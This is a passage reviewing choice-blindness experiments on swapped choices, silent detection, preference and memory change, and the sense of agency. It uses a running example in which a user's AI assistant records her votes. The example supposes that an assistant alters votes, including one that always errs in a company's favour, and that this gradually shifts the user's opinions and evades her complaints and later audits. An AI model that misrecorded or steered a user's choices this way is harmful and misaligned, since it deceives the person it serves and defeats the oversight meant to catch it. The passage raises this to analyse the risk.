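Grassi and colleagues describe their results as "conclusive evidence of covert detection". The results are nearly conclusive evidence that some people notice swaps and say nothing. In the photograph experiment, 30 of the 41 participants described the changed pictures in answer to the open question, before anyone had told them about the swaps. They included people who had never objected during a trial, one of whom said, "From time to time I was shown the wrong picture".

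Their broader conclusion, that the results suggest "no failure of detection" but only a reluctance to report, is much less secure.

One difficulty is the number of swaps. Half of the choices that participants had to explain were false, whereas the original face experiment had three swaps in 15 trials. In the photograph experiment, the odds that a participant would object nearly doubled with each further swap, so people were becoming suspicious. Someone who has caught the fifth swap may look back at the first and reinterpret an odd moment that they had barely registered, and the 31 people who later picked out the first swap had been through seven more by then.

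In an older experiment, reported in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014) asked 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16 to make five choices on a computer and swapped only one, a choice between two classroom chairs. About one in ten pupils objected in the written reasons they gave at the time, but more than half identified the swap in a later questionnaire. So a large gap between early and late reports can appear without a long run of suspicious trials. However, the questionnaire told pupils that the researchers had altered some people's choices, which may have prompted some of them to work out what had happened.

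The same problem affects the memory test. A participant might see a lake beside a mountain on the sheet and remember explaining why she had chosen the lake, even though she likes the mountain far more. Now that she knows about the swaps, she can infer that this was one of them, even if she noticed nothing at the time. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that such hindsight may have influenced the answers. The low rate of false positives shows that people weren't guessing, but they could still have realised only when they took the test.

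The results with faces look much less favourable to covert detection, since participants could later pick out only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. But the memory test worked badly with faces in general. Participants picked out only 52.7% of the swaps that they *had* reported, and they had obviously noticed those. A rough correction is possible if we assume that silent noticers remember a swap as well as people who objected to it, and that people who noticed nothing pick it out only as often as they wrongly pick out an unaltered trial. If *p* is the share of unreported swaps that people noticed, then for faces

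0.527*p* + 0.087(1 − *p*) = 0.294

which gives *p* ≈ 0.47. The same calculation for photographs, with 86.5% of reported swaps picked out later, gives *p* ≈ 0.96. On these estimates, participants truly missed about one in five of all the face swaps and hardly any of the photograph swaps.

Neither assumption is quite safe. Objecting aloud probably makes a swap easier to remember, so the calculation may undercount silent noticers, while hindsight would make it overcount them. The estimate for faces also rests on only 68 unreported swaps. Grassi and colleagues report that 65.5% of the unreported swaps in the two experiments were covert detections. The estimate for faces is still more informative than this overall figure, because two thirds of those swaps come from the photograph experiment, where covert detection was far more common.

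The photograph task may also have made it unusually easy to say nothing. Participants were guessing which picture had scored higher in a contest, and people in a computer experiment naturally assume that an odd picture is there for a purpose. Someone who has just taken a card from another person's hand has fewer innocent explanations for a mismatch, and may conclude that they misremembered. Grassi and colleagues accept that people probably stay silent for different reasons in card-trick experiments, but they see no reason why covert detection should be limited to computer experiments.

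### What a wider pupil means

Pupils widen with mental effort, and they might also widen in response to a mismatch that the person isn't aware of. So if people's pupils widen at a swap they don't report, that doesn't prove they noticed it.

The best evidence would come from swaps that participants neither reported nor picked out later. The photograph experiment produced only 16 usable recordings of such swaps, from 11 people. Their pupils were slightly wider than on unaltered trials, but with so few recordings the difference could easily be due to chance. In the face experiment, pupils widened reliably on such swaps. Participants may have noticed the swaps and then forgotten them, which is plausible with unfamiliar faces. Or pupils may be able to widen without the person noticing anything, in which case pupil widening is poor evidence of covert detection.

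The Lund researchers had already used pupil measurements to argue the opposite. Pärnamets's doctoral thesis, *Observing and influencing preferences in real time* (2015), summarises an experiment in which 76 people each made 36 choices between faces, with false feedback on eight. After each choice, participants indicated which of six facial features had mattered most to them, or selected a seventh option to say that they preferred the other face. They detected 59% of the swaps. When they detected a swap, their pupils were wider, they answered faster, and they spent less time looking at the face than when they accepted one.

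If participants noticed every swap and played along with some of them, one might expect their eyes to behave similarly each time. Pärnamets therefore took the differences as evidence that people do not accept swaps to please the experimenter. He and his colleagues described the work again in a 2023 preprint. According to Grassi and colleagues, the preprint reported that pupils widened more on accepted swaps than on unaltered trials, but less than on detected swaps. Participants were also slower and less confident on accepted swaps. Pärnamets and his colleagues attributed this to extra mental effort by people who were unaware of the swap, while Grassi and colleagues attribute it to surprise.

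We can't tell which of these readings is right from averages alone. Suppose a person's pupils widen by ten units when they notice a swap. If the average for accepted swaps is five units, participants might have noticed half of the swaps, or every swap might have produced a weak response without anyone noticing. Grassi and colleagues favour a mixture, and point out that the Lund experiment had no memory test to separate the swaps people had noticed from the rest.

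A mixture of noticed and unnoticed swaps could also explain why the two groups disagree about whether pupils respond less to unreported swaps. Grassi and colleagues found that pupils responded about as strongly to unreported photograph swaps as to reported ones, which is what we would expect if people had noticed nearly all of them. If people in the Lund experiment noticed only some of the swaps they accepted, their average response should fall between the responses to noticed and unnoticed swaps. The face experiment in Tübingen doesn't fit this so well, because participants noticed only about half of the swaps they didn't report, by the estimate above, yet their pupils were no narrower than on the reported ones. But only 21 people had usable recordings, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

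Brain scans don't settle the question either. In a 2024 study cited by Grassi and colleagues, Vogel and colleagues found that swaps activated areas involved in surprise and in monitoring errors, but activity in those areas doesn't show that the person was aware of anything. Researchers could ask after every trial whether this was the picture the participant chose, but that would prompt participants to look for swaps.

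### What helps people notice

People are more likely to notice a swap if their original choice was easy to remember. This is probably the main reason Grassi and colleagues' participants did so much better with colour photographs than with unfamiliar faces in black and white. Familiarity also seems to help. Grassi and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Somerville and McGowan in which children choosing between chocolate brands they knew caught about 85% of the swaps.

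The evidence on similarity is less consistent. In the Tübingen face experiment, people reported fewer swaps between faces of similar attractiveness and later picked out fewer of them, which suggests that similarity affected noticing as well as reporting. With photographs, a comparable difference in beauty ratings had no clear effect. Physical likeness between the faces also did not matter in the original experiment.

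Facial expression affects detection too. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) had 60 Chinese students choose between pairs of sad faces and between pairs of neutral ones, and swapped three choices of each kind. Counting immediate and later reports together, the students caught 17.8% of the swaps between sad faces and 34.4% of those between neutral faces. A second group of 60 showed no such difference between happy and neutral faces. Students who mentioned fewer facial features when explaining their choices between sad faces also tended to catch fewer swaps between them. Wang and colleagues suggest that people take in less detail from a sad face because they find it less attractive, which would weaken the memory they need to notice a swap. This suggestion is tentative because they hadn't planned to analyse the explanations in this way.

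Remembering the choice isn't enough, however. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic they found 20 women's faces, from 1 to 10. Two seconds after each rating, participants saw the face again with their score, and for half of the faces they were asked to write down their reasons. For three of those ten faces, the researchers had changed the score by three points. Participants objected to 40.5% of the false scores.

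The researchers then told participants that some scores had been false and asked them to recall their original ones. Participants recalled the exact score 46.2% of the time when the researchers had altered it and 45.8% of the time when they hadn't. They repeated the false score in only about 3% of cases. They recalled the original 42.7% of the time when they had accepted the false score and 52.3% of the time when they had objected to it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The false scores pulled people's answers slightly toward them but hadn't replaced the originals.

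Sagana and colleagues acknowledge that participants may partly have been rating the faces afresh instead of remembering. Still, the result casts doubt on Grassi and colleagues' assumption that anyone who remembers their choice will notice when the outcome contradicts it. A person can remember their choice and never compare it with what is on the screen. The pension investors did something like this when they described the fund they had originally chosen while a different one was in front of them. Some of Sagana and colleagues' participants may have noticed the mismatch and said nothing, but the experiment could not reliably check this.

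Researchers have had little success in getting people to make the comparison more carefully by making the choice matter more to them. In the experiment with classroom chairs, Sauerland and colleagues told some of the pupils that their headmaster wanted to know what they preferred and that their answers would affect what the school bought. About 11% of these pupils objected at once, compared with about 10% of those who weren't told this. The rates for later reports were also close, at 58% and 55%.

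Sauerland and colleagues also tested 117 children aged seven to ten with toy animals and foods. An experimenter asked them either which of two toys they liked better or a factual question, such as which animal was faster. The experimenter then put both toys into a box and took out the one the child had not chosen. The type of question made no consistent difference to whether children caught the swap. Older children caught more of the toy swaps than younger ones.

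At the end, each child received as a present the eraser they had turned down at the start. Roughly half pointed this out, and the others went home with the wrong eraser without objecting. This is one of the few swaps in the literature with a real, if small, consequence. Some children may have forgotten which eraser they had picked, and others may have thought it rude to correct a present. Sauerland and colleagues doubt that fear of losing the gift kept many children quiet, because they objected to the eraser about as often as to the toys.

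The chance of a prize also had no detectable effect on how many swaps people reported in the photograph experiment. Grassi and colleagues told half of their participants that correct choices would improve their chances of winning a €50 voucher. But both groups said they were highly motivated, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. None of these experiments involved anything that people would have greatly minded losing, so they show only that mild encouragement to care does little.

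### What makes people speak up

Confidence seems to affect reporting more than noticing. In Grassi and colleagues' experiments, each extra point on a nine-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of an immediate objection by about 1.5 for photographs and 1.7 for faces. Confidence was only weakly related, if at all, to whether people picked out the swap later. So people who were unsure of a choice often seem to have noticed the change and accepted it. One participant described a choice as "a 50:50 decision" while explaining the wrong picture. It is reasonable for someone with only a faint preference between two pictures not to object when the wrong one appears.

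Whether people object also depends on their opinion of the experimenter. Marchant and colleagues explain this using signal detection theory, a standard way of modelling decisions made on uncertain evidence. In their account, a swap produces an internal error signal that varies in strength, and the person objects only if the signal passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how likely they think it is that something has gone wrong, and on how bad the consequences of saying so would be. A lower threshold should make people catch more swaps, but also object more often when nothing has changed.

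In Marchant and colleagues' first experiment, 77 students made 15 choices between faces on a computer. After the eighth choice, a fake Windows error appeared for two of the three groups, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. He acted confident with one group and visibly struggled with the other. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had seen him struggle reported it, compared with 11% of those who had seen him act confident and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the final swap, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

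In the second experiment, the actor posed as another participant in the waiting room and talked about the laboratory's reputation. Five of the 20 students who heard that the researchers were unreliable caught the first swap, compared with none of the 21 who heard good things. The effect also faded on later swaps. A third experiment, with 442 people online, used only the wording of a welcome message. The difference was much smaller and again limited to the first swap.

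False alarms can be used to test the threshold account. In the waiting-room experiment, students who distrusted the laboratory objected to 2.9% of unaltered choices, compared with 0.4% for the others, and there was a similar but smaller rise in the online experiment. This suggests that distrust made people more willing to object, not just better at spotting swaps. The support is only partial, though, because there was no such rise in the experiment with the fake error. Participants' confidence in their choices didn't depend on what they had heard or seen, which suggests that the hints changed their opinion of the researchers but not of themselves.

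These experiments also limit how much social awkwardness can explain. Participants justified each choice by clicking a button on a computer, such as "Eyes" or "Nose". In the first two experiments, another button was labelled "I chose the other card", so nobody had to interrupt or contradict a stranger. Even so, students caught only about one in five swaps in the first experiment and 14% in the second. Someone who blames their own memory might still avoid the button, but embarrassment alone is unlikely to produce rates that low.

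Personality doesn't seem to explain much either. Among the German pupils, Sauerland and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of swaps reported and scores on a questionnaire measuring desire for others' approval. Several other studies have looked for a link with social desirability or compliance, and most found none. Whether someone speaks up may depend more on the situation than on how agreeable they are.

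The largest difference comes from a 2013 experiment by Petitmengin and colleagues. Marchant and colleagues report that people detected 80% of swaps when an interviewer helped them go back over how they had made their choice, and 33% without this guided interview. Describing a choice in detail may strengthen the memory of it, so that a mismatch stands out. It may also make people more willing to trust that memory over the photograph in their hand. The detection rates don't show which effect mattered more, but they suggest that most people who miss a swap could have caught it with this kind of help.

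### When nobody reports the swap

In the laboratory, a participant who notices a swap and says nothing loses nothing. If Ruth notices and says nothing, the company still counts her vote for the pay plan, just as if she had never noticed. But she still knows what she wanted, so she could correct the record if she came to doubt it, and she might trust her assistant a little less.

She could easily stay silent for reasons similar to the participants'. She could assume that she had pressed the wrong button or that the digest contained a harmless display error. Outside a laboratory, she couldn't assume the wrong answer was part of an experiment, but she might well think the assistant had a good reason for it.

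Blaming herself would usually be sensible, too. Suppose, as before, that the assistant gets one decision in a thousand wrong, and that Ruth presses the wrong button or misremembers her choice once in a hundred. Out of a thousand decisions, she would see about 11 mismatches, ten of them her own fault. If she always blamed herself, she would be right ten times out of 11, but she would let through every error the assistant made. If the assistant became ten times more accurate, she would have even more reason to doubt herself when it was wrong.

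Repetition wouldn't help her much either. Grassi and colleagues' participants met eight swaps in a single session and grew bolder as it went on. At 200 decisions a day, Ruth would meet a swap about once every five days, among a thousand decisions that went through correctly. It could take her months to see a pattern, especially if she had explained each case away.

If the company that makes the assistant relied on complaints to count errors, and its customers behaved like the people choosing photographs, it would learn of 56% of the mistakes, although customers had noticed nearly all of them. Ruth's wrong vote could easily be among the unreported mistakes. She might not mention it even if her friend asked, because she thought she had pressed the wrong button.

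## How an accepted swap changes later preferences and memories

A false record does less harm if it doesn't change Ruth's opinion. To test whether opinions change, researchers swap a choice and later ask people to choose between the same options again, or to rate them, without a swap. People also change their answers for other reasons, so the researchers use the choices they didn't swap as a baseline and count only the extra change as an effect of the swap.

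### Choosing between the same faces twice

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the card trick with 40 people, most of them students. Participants chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs and explained six of their choices, three of which the experimenter had swapped. After each explanation, they rated both faces from 1 to 10. They then went through all 15 pairs again with no swaps, and rated every face on its own in random order.

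Participants picked the face they had originally chosen again 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56.6% of the time after a swap. In the final ratings, they scored that face 1.2 points above the other without a swap and 0.2 points above it after one. The gap shrank mostly because participants gave the rejected face higher ratings after a swap.

Participants kept their original choice after 82.5% of the swaps they detected and 43.8% of those they didn't. This difference probably exaggerates the effect of accepting a swap. Someone who barely prefers one face is more likely to miss the swap and, even without a swap, to choose differently next time. Comparing all swapped choices with all unswapped ones avoids this problem, because the experimenter decided which choices to swap.

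Familiarity might also explain the change, since people tend to like things more as they see them more often, and participants spent extra time looking at whichever face they had to explain. Johansson and colleagues tested this in a second experiment. Twenty people went through the swaps without the ratings, and repeated 83.3% of their unswapped choices and 61.6% of their swapped ones. The experimenter openly gave another 20 people either the chosen or the rejected face to look at for ten seconds. This group repeated their choice 88.3% of the time after looking at the chosen face and 78.3% after looking at the rejected one.

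Familiarity probably isn't the whole mechanism, but it may be part of it, although Johansson and colleagues ruled it out. The drop from looking alone was ten points, nearly half the 22-point drop after a swap. That ten-point drop was not statistically significant, and with 20 people in each group, the experiment can't show how much familiarity contributes.

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, raised a different objection. Participants in the first experiment had always rated the face they had supposedly chosen first, so they could have saved effort by giving that face the higher score and then staying consistent. The second experiment counts against this as a full explanation, because its participants rated no faces and still changed their choices.

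Taya and colleagues moved the ratings to the end of the session. Their 32 participants in Singapore each made 20 choices on a computer and explained ten, five of which had been swapped. About six minutes later, on average, they rated each face separately. They rated the face they had originally chosen above the rejected one by 0.68 standard deviations of their own ratings for choices they had not explained, 0.91 for real choices they had explained and 0.38 for swapped ones. So the swap weakened the original preference without reversing it on average. Participants rated the rejected face higher in 23.8% of swapped pairs and 14.6% of other pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

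When 25 of the participants rated the faces again about 16 days later, the effect was gone. The leads were now between 0.54 and 0.58 for all three kinds of choice. But Taya and colleagues had explained the trick at the end of the first session, so the effect may have faded by itself, or it may have ended because people learned that the choice wasn't theirs.

### The artefact that can look like a change of preference

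Psychologists have claimed since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected one's goes down. Chen and Risen argued in 2010 that this would happen even if choosing had no effect on people's preferences.

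Suppose Ruth's true liking for one painting is 7 and for another is 5, but her ratings vary by a point from day to day, and today she gives both a 6. If she has to choose between them, she will probably take the one she really prefers. If her next ratings are accurate, she will give them 7 and 5. The gap between her ratings will have grown by two points even though her preference hasn't changed, because her choice only indicated which way the first ratings were wrong.

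Johansson and colleagues explain that Chen and Risen demonstrated this by asking people to rate paintings twice before choosing between them. The ratings spread apart in the usual way, although the later choice couldn't have caused it.

A swap avoids the problem because the experimenter, not the participant's taste, determines which face the participant believes they chose. Johansson and colleagues pooled the swapped and untouched choices and found that participants were more likely to choose the left-hand face in the second round if they had been led to believe they chose it in the first than if they had been led to believe they chose the right-hand one.

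*I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes another solution, in which 20 people made a "blind" choice between two faces they liked equally, so their preferences could not guide it. Their ratings of the "chosen" face still rose. Johansson and colleagues cite similar work by Sharot's group on holiday destinations, where some changes were still present up to three years later. Nobody in these experiments made a real choice, so believing they had chosen seems to be enough to change people's preferences.

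### Political opinions a week later

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether a shift could last by waiting a week before revealing the trick. Participants at Lund University rated 12 political statements on a tablet, such as whether the state should take schools back from local councils. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, two of which the software had moved to the other side of the scale. Half only had to read each statement aloud and say where they stood, while the others also had to give their reasons. Anyone could press a button to change an answer.

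Participants rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later, and again after about a week. The first experiment had 140 participants, and the second, which repeated it, had 232. In both, participants corrected about half of the false answers.

| | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra shift towards the false answer, all swaps (100-point scale) | 12.8 | 4.6 | 12.1 | 7.3 |
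| Opinions now on the other side, accepted swaps | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Opinions now on the other side, untouched answers | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

A week later, swaps had shifted opinions by a modest five to seven points or so on average, but that average includes the half of swaps that participants corrected on the spot. Where participants had accepted the false answer, more than four in ten opinions were still on the opposite side from the original answer. Some of those would have drifted across anyway, because people were less confident about the answers whose swaps they accepted. But drift alone can't explain the results, because it would affect untouched answers just as much, and swapped answers as a whole would then show no extra shift.

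The change can also spread to a question that nobody tampered with. In the Swedish election survey, Hall and colleagues altered answers on individual issues, then asked people again how they intended to vote. As many as 48% were willing to consider changing coalition, while opinion polls had found at most 10% of voters open to a swing. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the pollsters hadn't discussed the issues with voters or shown them a false total. Being willing to consider a change is also much weaker than making one. The researchers explained the trick soon afterwards, so the survey can't show whether the openness would have lasted until election day.

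Rieznik and colleagues saw no such shift in Buenos Aires, but *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people in the United States see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily". So there is good evidence that a swap can change someone's opinion on a specific issue for a week, but much weaker evidence that it can change their vote.

### What witnesses remember

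Cochran (2015), in *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, applied the method to memories of an event. He showed students an online slideshow in which a thief steals a woman's wallet, then asked ten questions about it, each answered on a 15-point scale. Later he showed them their answers, with three of the ten moved by four points. A student who had said the thief was 5 feet 10 inches tall might now see 6 feet, or 5 feet 8 inches. About 15 minutes later, the students answered the same questions again.

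Among the 165 students he analysed, answers to the altered questions moved about one point towards the false version, while answers to the unaltered questions did not move overall. When students changed an altered answer, 81.5% of the changes were towards the false version. *Memory blindness*, the 2016 journal article by Cochran and three colleagues, adds an experiment in which witnesses picked a suspect from a lineup. Most participants did not notice the alterations, and their memories again shifted to match the false reports.

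An accepted swap can also change how people describe their own health. Cochran describes an experiment by Merckelbach and colleagues in which people filled in a checklist of 90 psychological symptoms and then explained two answers that the researchers had altered. The 63% who accepted both alterations reported more of those symptoms afterwards and still a week later, while the rest showed no such change.

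### Why the preference moves

According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people often work out what they think by observing what they do, much as they would with somebody else. If Ruth voted for a pay plan, for example, she would infer that she must have thought it fair. According to cognitive dissonance theory, however, voting for a plan she disagrees with makes her uncomfortable, and she changes her opinion to relieve the discomfort.

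The two theories make almost identical predictions here, as Johansson and colleagues acknowledge. They favoured self-perception because, in an experiment they had not yet published, pupils were no wider on accepted swaps than on ordinary trials, which suggested that people felt no conflict. The Lund and Tübingen groups both later found wider pupils on accepted swaps. This makes the argument much weaker, although wider pupils don't necessarily mean discomfort.

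Cochran's experiment included a more direct test of self-perception. He told half of the students that the answers on the screen were their own and the other half that they came from another participant. If people were drawing conclusions from their own behaviour, the students who thought the answers were their own should have shifted more. Instead, the two groups shifted equally on one measure, and on the other the students who thought they were reading someone else's answers shifted more.

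This is a problem for self-perception as an explanation of altered memories. It is less of a problem for preferences, because Ruth can't learn her own taste in faces from a stranger's, as she could learn a thief's height from another witness's report. Students reading answers presented as their own could also notice that the answers were wrong, which may have weakened the effect.

A simpler possibility is that people remember the false answer and repeat it. A swap can damage source memory, which is memory of where an idea, text or choice came from. In a 2007 experiment by Henkel and Mather that Cochran describes, people who received false reminders of their past choices attributed more good features to the option they had supposedly chosen, including some that weren't in the original descriptions. But repetition doesn't explain all the results. Sagana and colleagues' participants hardly ever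 repeated a false score when asked to recall their own, and people who accepted a false political answer usually ended up between it and their original one. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people weigh two conflicting records of what they think, which is sensible when both seem to be their own.

Arguing for a false answer may strengthen its effect on later opinions. A week after accepting a false answer, participants who had given reasons for it were about 20 points from their original opinion, compared with about 10 for those who had only confirmed it. The second group shifted too, so giving reasons can't be necessary for the effect.

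The evidence that giving reasons adds to the shift in opinion is weaker than these figures suggest. Participants who had to give reasons also corrected slightly more swaps, so those who still accepted one may have had weaker opinions to start with. Across all swaps, corrected or not, having to give reasons made no statistically significant difference to the shift in either experiment. Among people who accepted a swapped answer, those who argued for it longer did not shift further.

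Finally, some people may have changed their minds. Ruth might read that she supported the plan, think about it again and decide that it is fair after all. In the second political experiment, participants who spent longer on a false answer before correcting it moved slightly towards it. Strandberg and colleagues had noticed informally that such participants often began defending the answer before correcting it, so these participants may have found some of their own arguments persuasive. To tell a conscious change of mind from a false belief about the past, researchers would need to ask people at the follow-up what they had originally answered, but Strandberg and colleagues asked only about their current views.

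These comparisons best support the conclusion that people's preferences can change because they believe they made a choice, even when they neither made that choice nor defended it. The comparisons don't show whether the belief works through inference, discomfort or memory.

### If the same swap happens again and again

If one accepted swap moves Ruth's opinion a little, several in the same direction might move it enough that she starts making the substituted choice herself. This is an inference, because none of the experiments described here swapped the same answer repeatedly. Strandberg and colleagues left the effect of reinforcing a false answer to future research.

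Their results allow a rough calculation. Suppose Ruth's opinion of generous pay plans is 25 on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for), and she votes on one every week. Each time, the assistant changes her vote and shows her an answer of 75. In the political experiments, an accepted swap moved opinions by about 21 points within minutes, and about 64% of that remained after a week. If every swap adds another 21 points and the total fades at that rate, her opinion will be about 38 when she votes the second time, 47 the third time and 52 the fourth, which is above the midpoint, so she will then vote "for" without any interference.

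Slightly different assumptions give a different answer. Twenty-one points is 42% of the distance from 25 to 75. If each swap covered 42% of whatever distance is left, instead of a fixed number of points, her opinion would level off at about 46 and she would still vote against. If we use the average for all swaps, including those people corrected, the effect is about 12 points, with half remaining after a week, and she never gets past 37. So repetition could plausibly reverse her vote, but only if she keeps accepting the swaps and the shifts accumulate without weakening much.

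She might well stop accepting them. Participants in the political experiments corrected about half of the false answers, and only about three in ten accepted both of theirs. Longer gaps between votes would also give her opinion more time to recover, so an annual vote on one company's pay plan is a much less promising target than a weekly shopping order.

The direction of the errors also matters. If an assistant sometimes turned "against" into "for" and sometimes did the reverse, it would push her both ways, and the shifts would tend to cancel out. An assistant that always erred in the company's favour would push her one way, even if it made no more mistakes in total.

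If Ruth's opinion did cross the midpoint, her own choices might help keep it there. In the experiment by Taya and colleagues, explaining a real choice strengthened the preference behind it. Ruth would now press "for" and write sincere notes about keeping good people, and the assistant could record every vote correctly. An auditor who began that week to compare her button presses with her recorded votes would find no mismatches.

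## What produces the feeling of having decided

When Ruth presses "against", she feels that she is the one voting, and normally she is. But once an assistant acts in her name, she might have that feeling about a vote she never cast, or lack it about one she did. Which mistakes she makes depends on what produces the feeling, which psychologists call the sense of agency. They have three main accounts of it. In the first, the brain predicts what a movement will do and compares the prediction with what happens. In the second, people infer afterwards that one of their thoughts caused what happened. In the third, people combine both kinds of clue and give more weight to whichever seems more reliable.

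### Checking a prediction

According to the comparator model, people feel that they caused something when the result they predicted matches the result they perceive. The model comes from research on movement. When Ruth moves her mouse, her brain sends a command to her arm and uses the same command to predict what she will see and feel. If the feedback matches the prediction, the movement feels like hers. If the pointer goes somewhere else, she senses that something has interfered.

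People with schizophrenia sometimes feel that an outside force is moving their bodies. This may be because their brains predict movements badly, so their own actions surprise them and seem to be someone else's. *Apparent Mental Causation* (Wegner and Wheatley, 1999) describes an experiment by Frith and Done that fits this explanation. Patients who had felt controlled in this way were worse than other patients at correcting their mistakes in a video game when they couldn't see what they were doing.

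The model is harder to apply to decisions than to movements. The brain can predict where a pointer will be a tenth of a second from now, but Ruth's goal of opposing an excessive pay plan has no single appearance to predict. A green tick, an e-mail or a line in a digest could each mean that she has achieved it. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection and suggests that people may check whether they have achieved such goals only occasionally, or only with deliberate effort, and otherwise assume that if the movement went well, they got what they wanted.

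Vogel and colleagues also count choice blindness as evidence against the model, because a brain that routinely compared outcomes with intentions should detect a swapped face. This argument is less convincing now that Grassi and colleagues have found that participants noticed many of the swaps they didn't report. The brain may often make the comparison even when the person doesn't object.

Even a perfect comparator wouldn't help Ruth much. The button responds as she expects when she presses it, and the assistant changes her answer afterwards. By the time the digest arrives, her brain's prediction about the click is long gone.

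### Inferring that a thought was the cause

Wegner and Wheatley proposed that the feeling comes from inferring that a thought caused an act, much as people infer that one billiard ball made another move. In their theory of apparent mental causation, people feel that they willed an act when a fitting thought comes just before it and no other cause is evident.

They ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. You think that a certain branch is about to move, and it does. You look away, look back, think it will move again, and it does. You would probably start to feel that you were moving it. But you wouldn't if the branch had moved before you thought of it, if you had thought of the branch and a nearby chicken had dropped to its knees instead, or if a lumberjack was shaking the trunk. These cases correspond to the theory's three conditions:

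- *Priority*: the thought comes before the act, at a suitable interval.
- *Consistency*: the thought fits the act.
- *Exclusivity*: the thought is the only apparent cause.

The interval between the thought and the act has to be short. Wegner and Wheatley estimated it at about three seconds, or 30 at most, based on how long people can hold something in mind without rehearsing it. So if someone thinks of tipping soup over her boss's head, forgets about it, and does it at a dinner party days later, she shouldn't feel that she willed it.

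According to the theory, a well-timed thought can make people feel responsible for something they didn't do, and another plausible cause can make them feel they weren't responsible for something they did.

Wegner and Wheatley tested the priority condition with 51 students and a picture from the children's book *I Spy* that showed about 50 small objects. Each student sat opposite a confederate posing as another student. The two rested their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and together moved a cursor slowly around the picture. After about 30 seconds, music in the student's headphones signalled that it was time to stop. The student also heard single words, such as "swan", which the experimenter had described as a mild distraction.

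On four of the trials, the confederate followed secret instructions to force the cursor to stop on a particular object. The student heard that object's name 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. Students rated every stop on a scale from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

Students gave the forced stops an average rating of 52, and the stops that the confederate had left to them an average of 56. They rated forced stops higher when they heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or one second after. The words probably hadn't led students to help move the cursor to the object, because when the confederate left the cursor alone, students stopped an average of 7.6 centimetres from an object they had just heard named and 7.8 centimetres from an object when the word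 referred to something else.

The evidence is thinner than the experiment's fame suggests. The confederate couldn't always force the stop, so only 27 to 40 students gave a usable rating at each interval, and only eight gave one at all four. The effect of timing depends on a single test that narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The scale is also hard to interpret. Neither end meant "my partner did this", and a student could have intended to stop on the swan without believing that they had caused the stop. Students had their hands on the board throughout, and both people were supposed to be stopping it, so feeling partly responsible wasn't much of an illusion.

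### Someone else's hands

The later experiments in *Vicarious Agency* (Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, 2004) removed most of that ambiguity by using hands that plainly belonged to another person. Each participant stood in front of a mirror in a smock, with their arms hidden at their sides. A helper stood behind them, out of sight, and reached through the sleeves, so that the helper's gloved hands appeared where the participant's would normally be. The helper then followed recorded instructions such as "wave hello with your right hand".

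Some participants heard the instructions too. Afterwards everyone rated how much they felt they had controlled the arms and consciously willed them to move, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

| Experiment | Participants | Heard the helper's instructions | Heard nothing | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 3.00 | 2.05 | None |
| 2 | 137 | 2.46 | 1.74 | 1.77 with instructions that didn't match the movements |
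| 3 | 123 | 2.02 | 1.82 | 2.55 with instructions three seconds early, 1.71 with instructions three seconds late |

The ratings generally follow the theory. Knowing what the hands were about to do raised the feeling of control, while wrong or late instructions left it no higher than silence did. But all the averages were well below the middle of the scale, and in the first experiment the instructions did not significantly change how much the arms looked or felt like the participant's own.

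The third experiment gives only weak support for the basic effect. The two groups that repeated the original comparison differed by just 0.2 points, which could easily be chance with 21 people in each. The effect was statistically significant only when Wegner and colleagues pooled four groups that had heard the instructions in time. One of these groups, which they had asked to copy the movements slightly under the smock, gave the highest rating, at 2.87. Another group tapped their legs instead and still gave 2.32, so copying the movements probably isn't essential.

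Ratings like these could reflect participants' guesses about what the experimenter hoped to find, so the second experiment also measured participants' skin conductance, which rises with arousal. The helper snapped a rubber band against their own wrist before and after the session. All participants reacted to the first snap, but only those who had heard matching instructions reacted as strongly to the second.

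That is harder to explain as politeness. But people who reported more control didn't react more strongly (the correlation was 0.05), so the instructions may have affected skin conductance in some other way, such as by keeping people's attention on the hands.

Later researchers found related effects with different tasks. Wegner and colleagues describe an experiment by Aarts, Custers and Wegner in which people tried to stop a moving square that the computer could also stop. People claimed more credit for stopping it if a cue had already put the stopping position in their minds. Linser and Goschke likewise found that people exposed to hidden cues overestimated their control over images they couldn't influence. These experiments support the general idea, but they can't show whether the *I Spy* result would hold in a larger sample with no missing stops.

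They also don't clearly favour Wegner's theory over the comparator model. Linser and Goschke explained their result as a match between anticipated and actual effects, which is much closer to the comparator model. A cue that previews an event gives the person both a thought that might have caused the event and a prediction that the event confirms.

On either account, the feeling is easy to produce by accident. Suppose Ruth's assistant displays "Approving the pay plan" for two seconds before it submits the vote. The message would warn her and perhaps give her time to object. If she didn't object, the message would also make the vote feel slightly more like her own, because it would make her think of approving the plan just before the assistant submitted the vote.

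### How easy the choice felt

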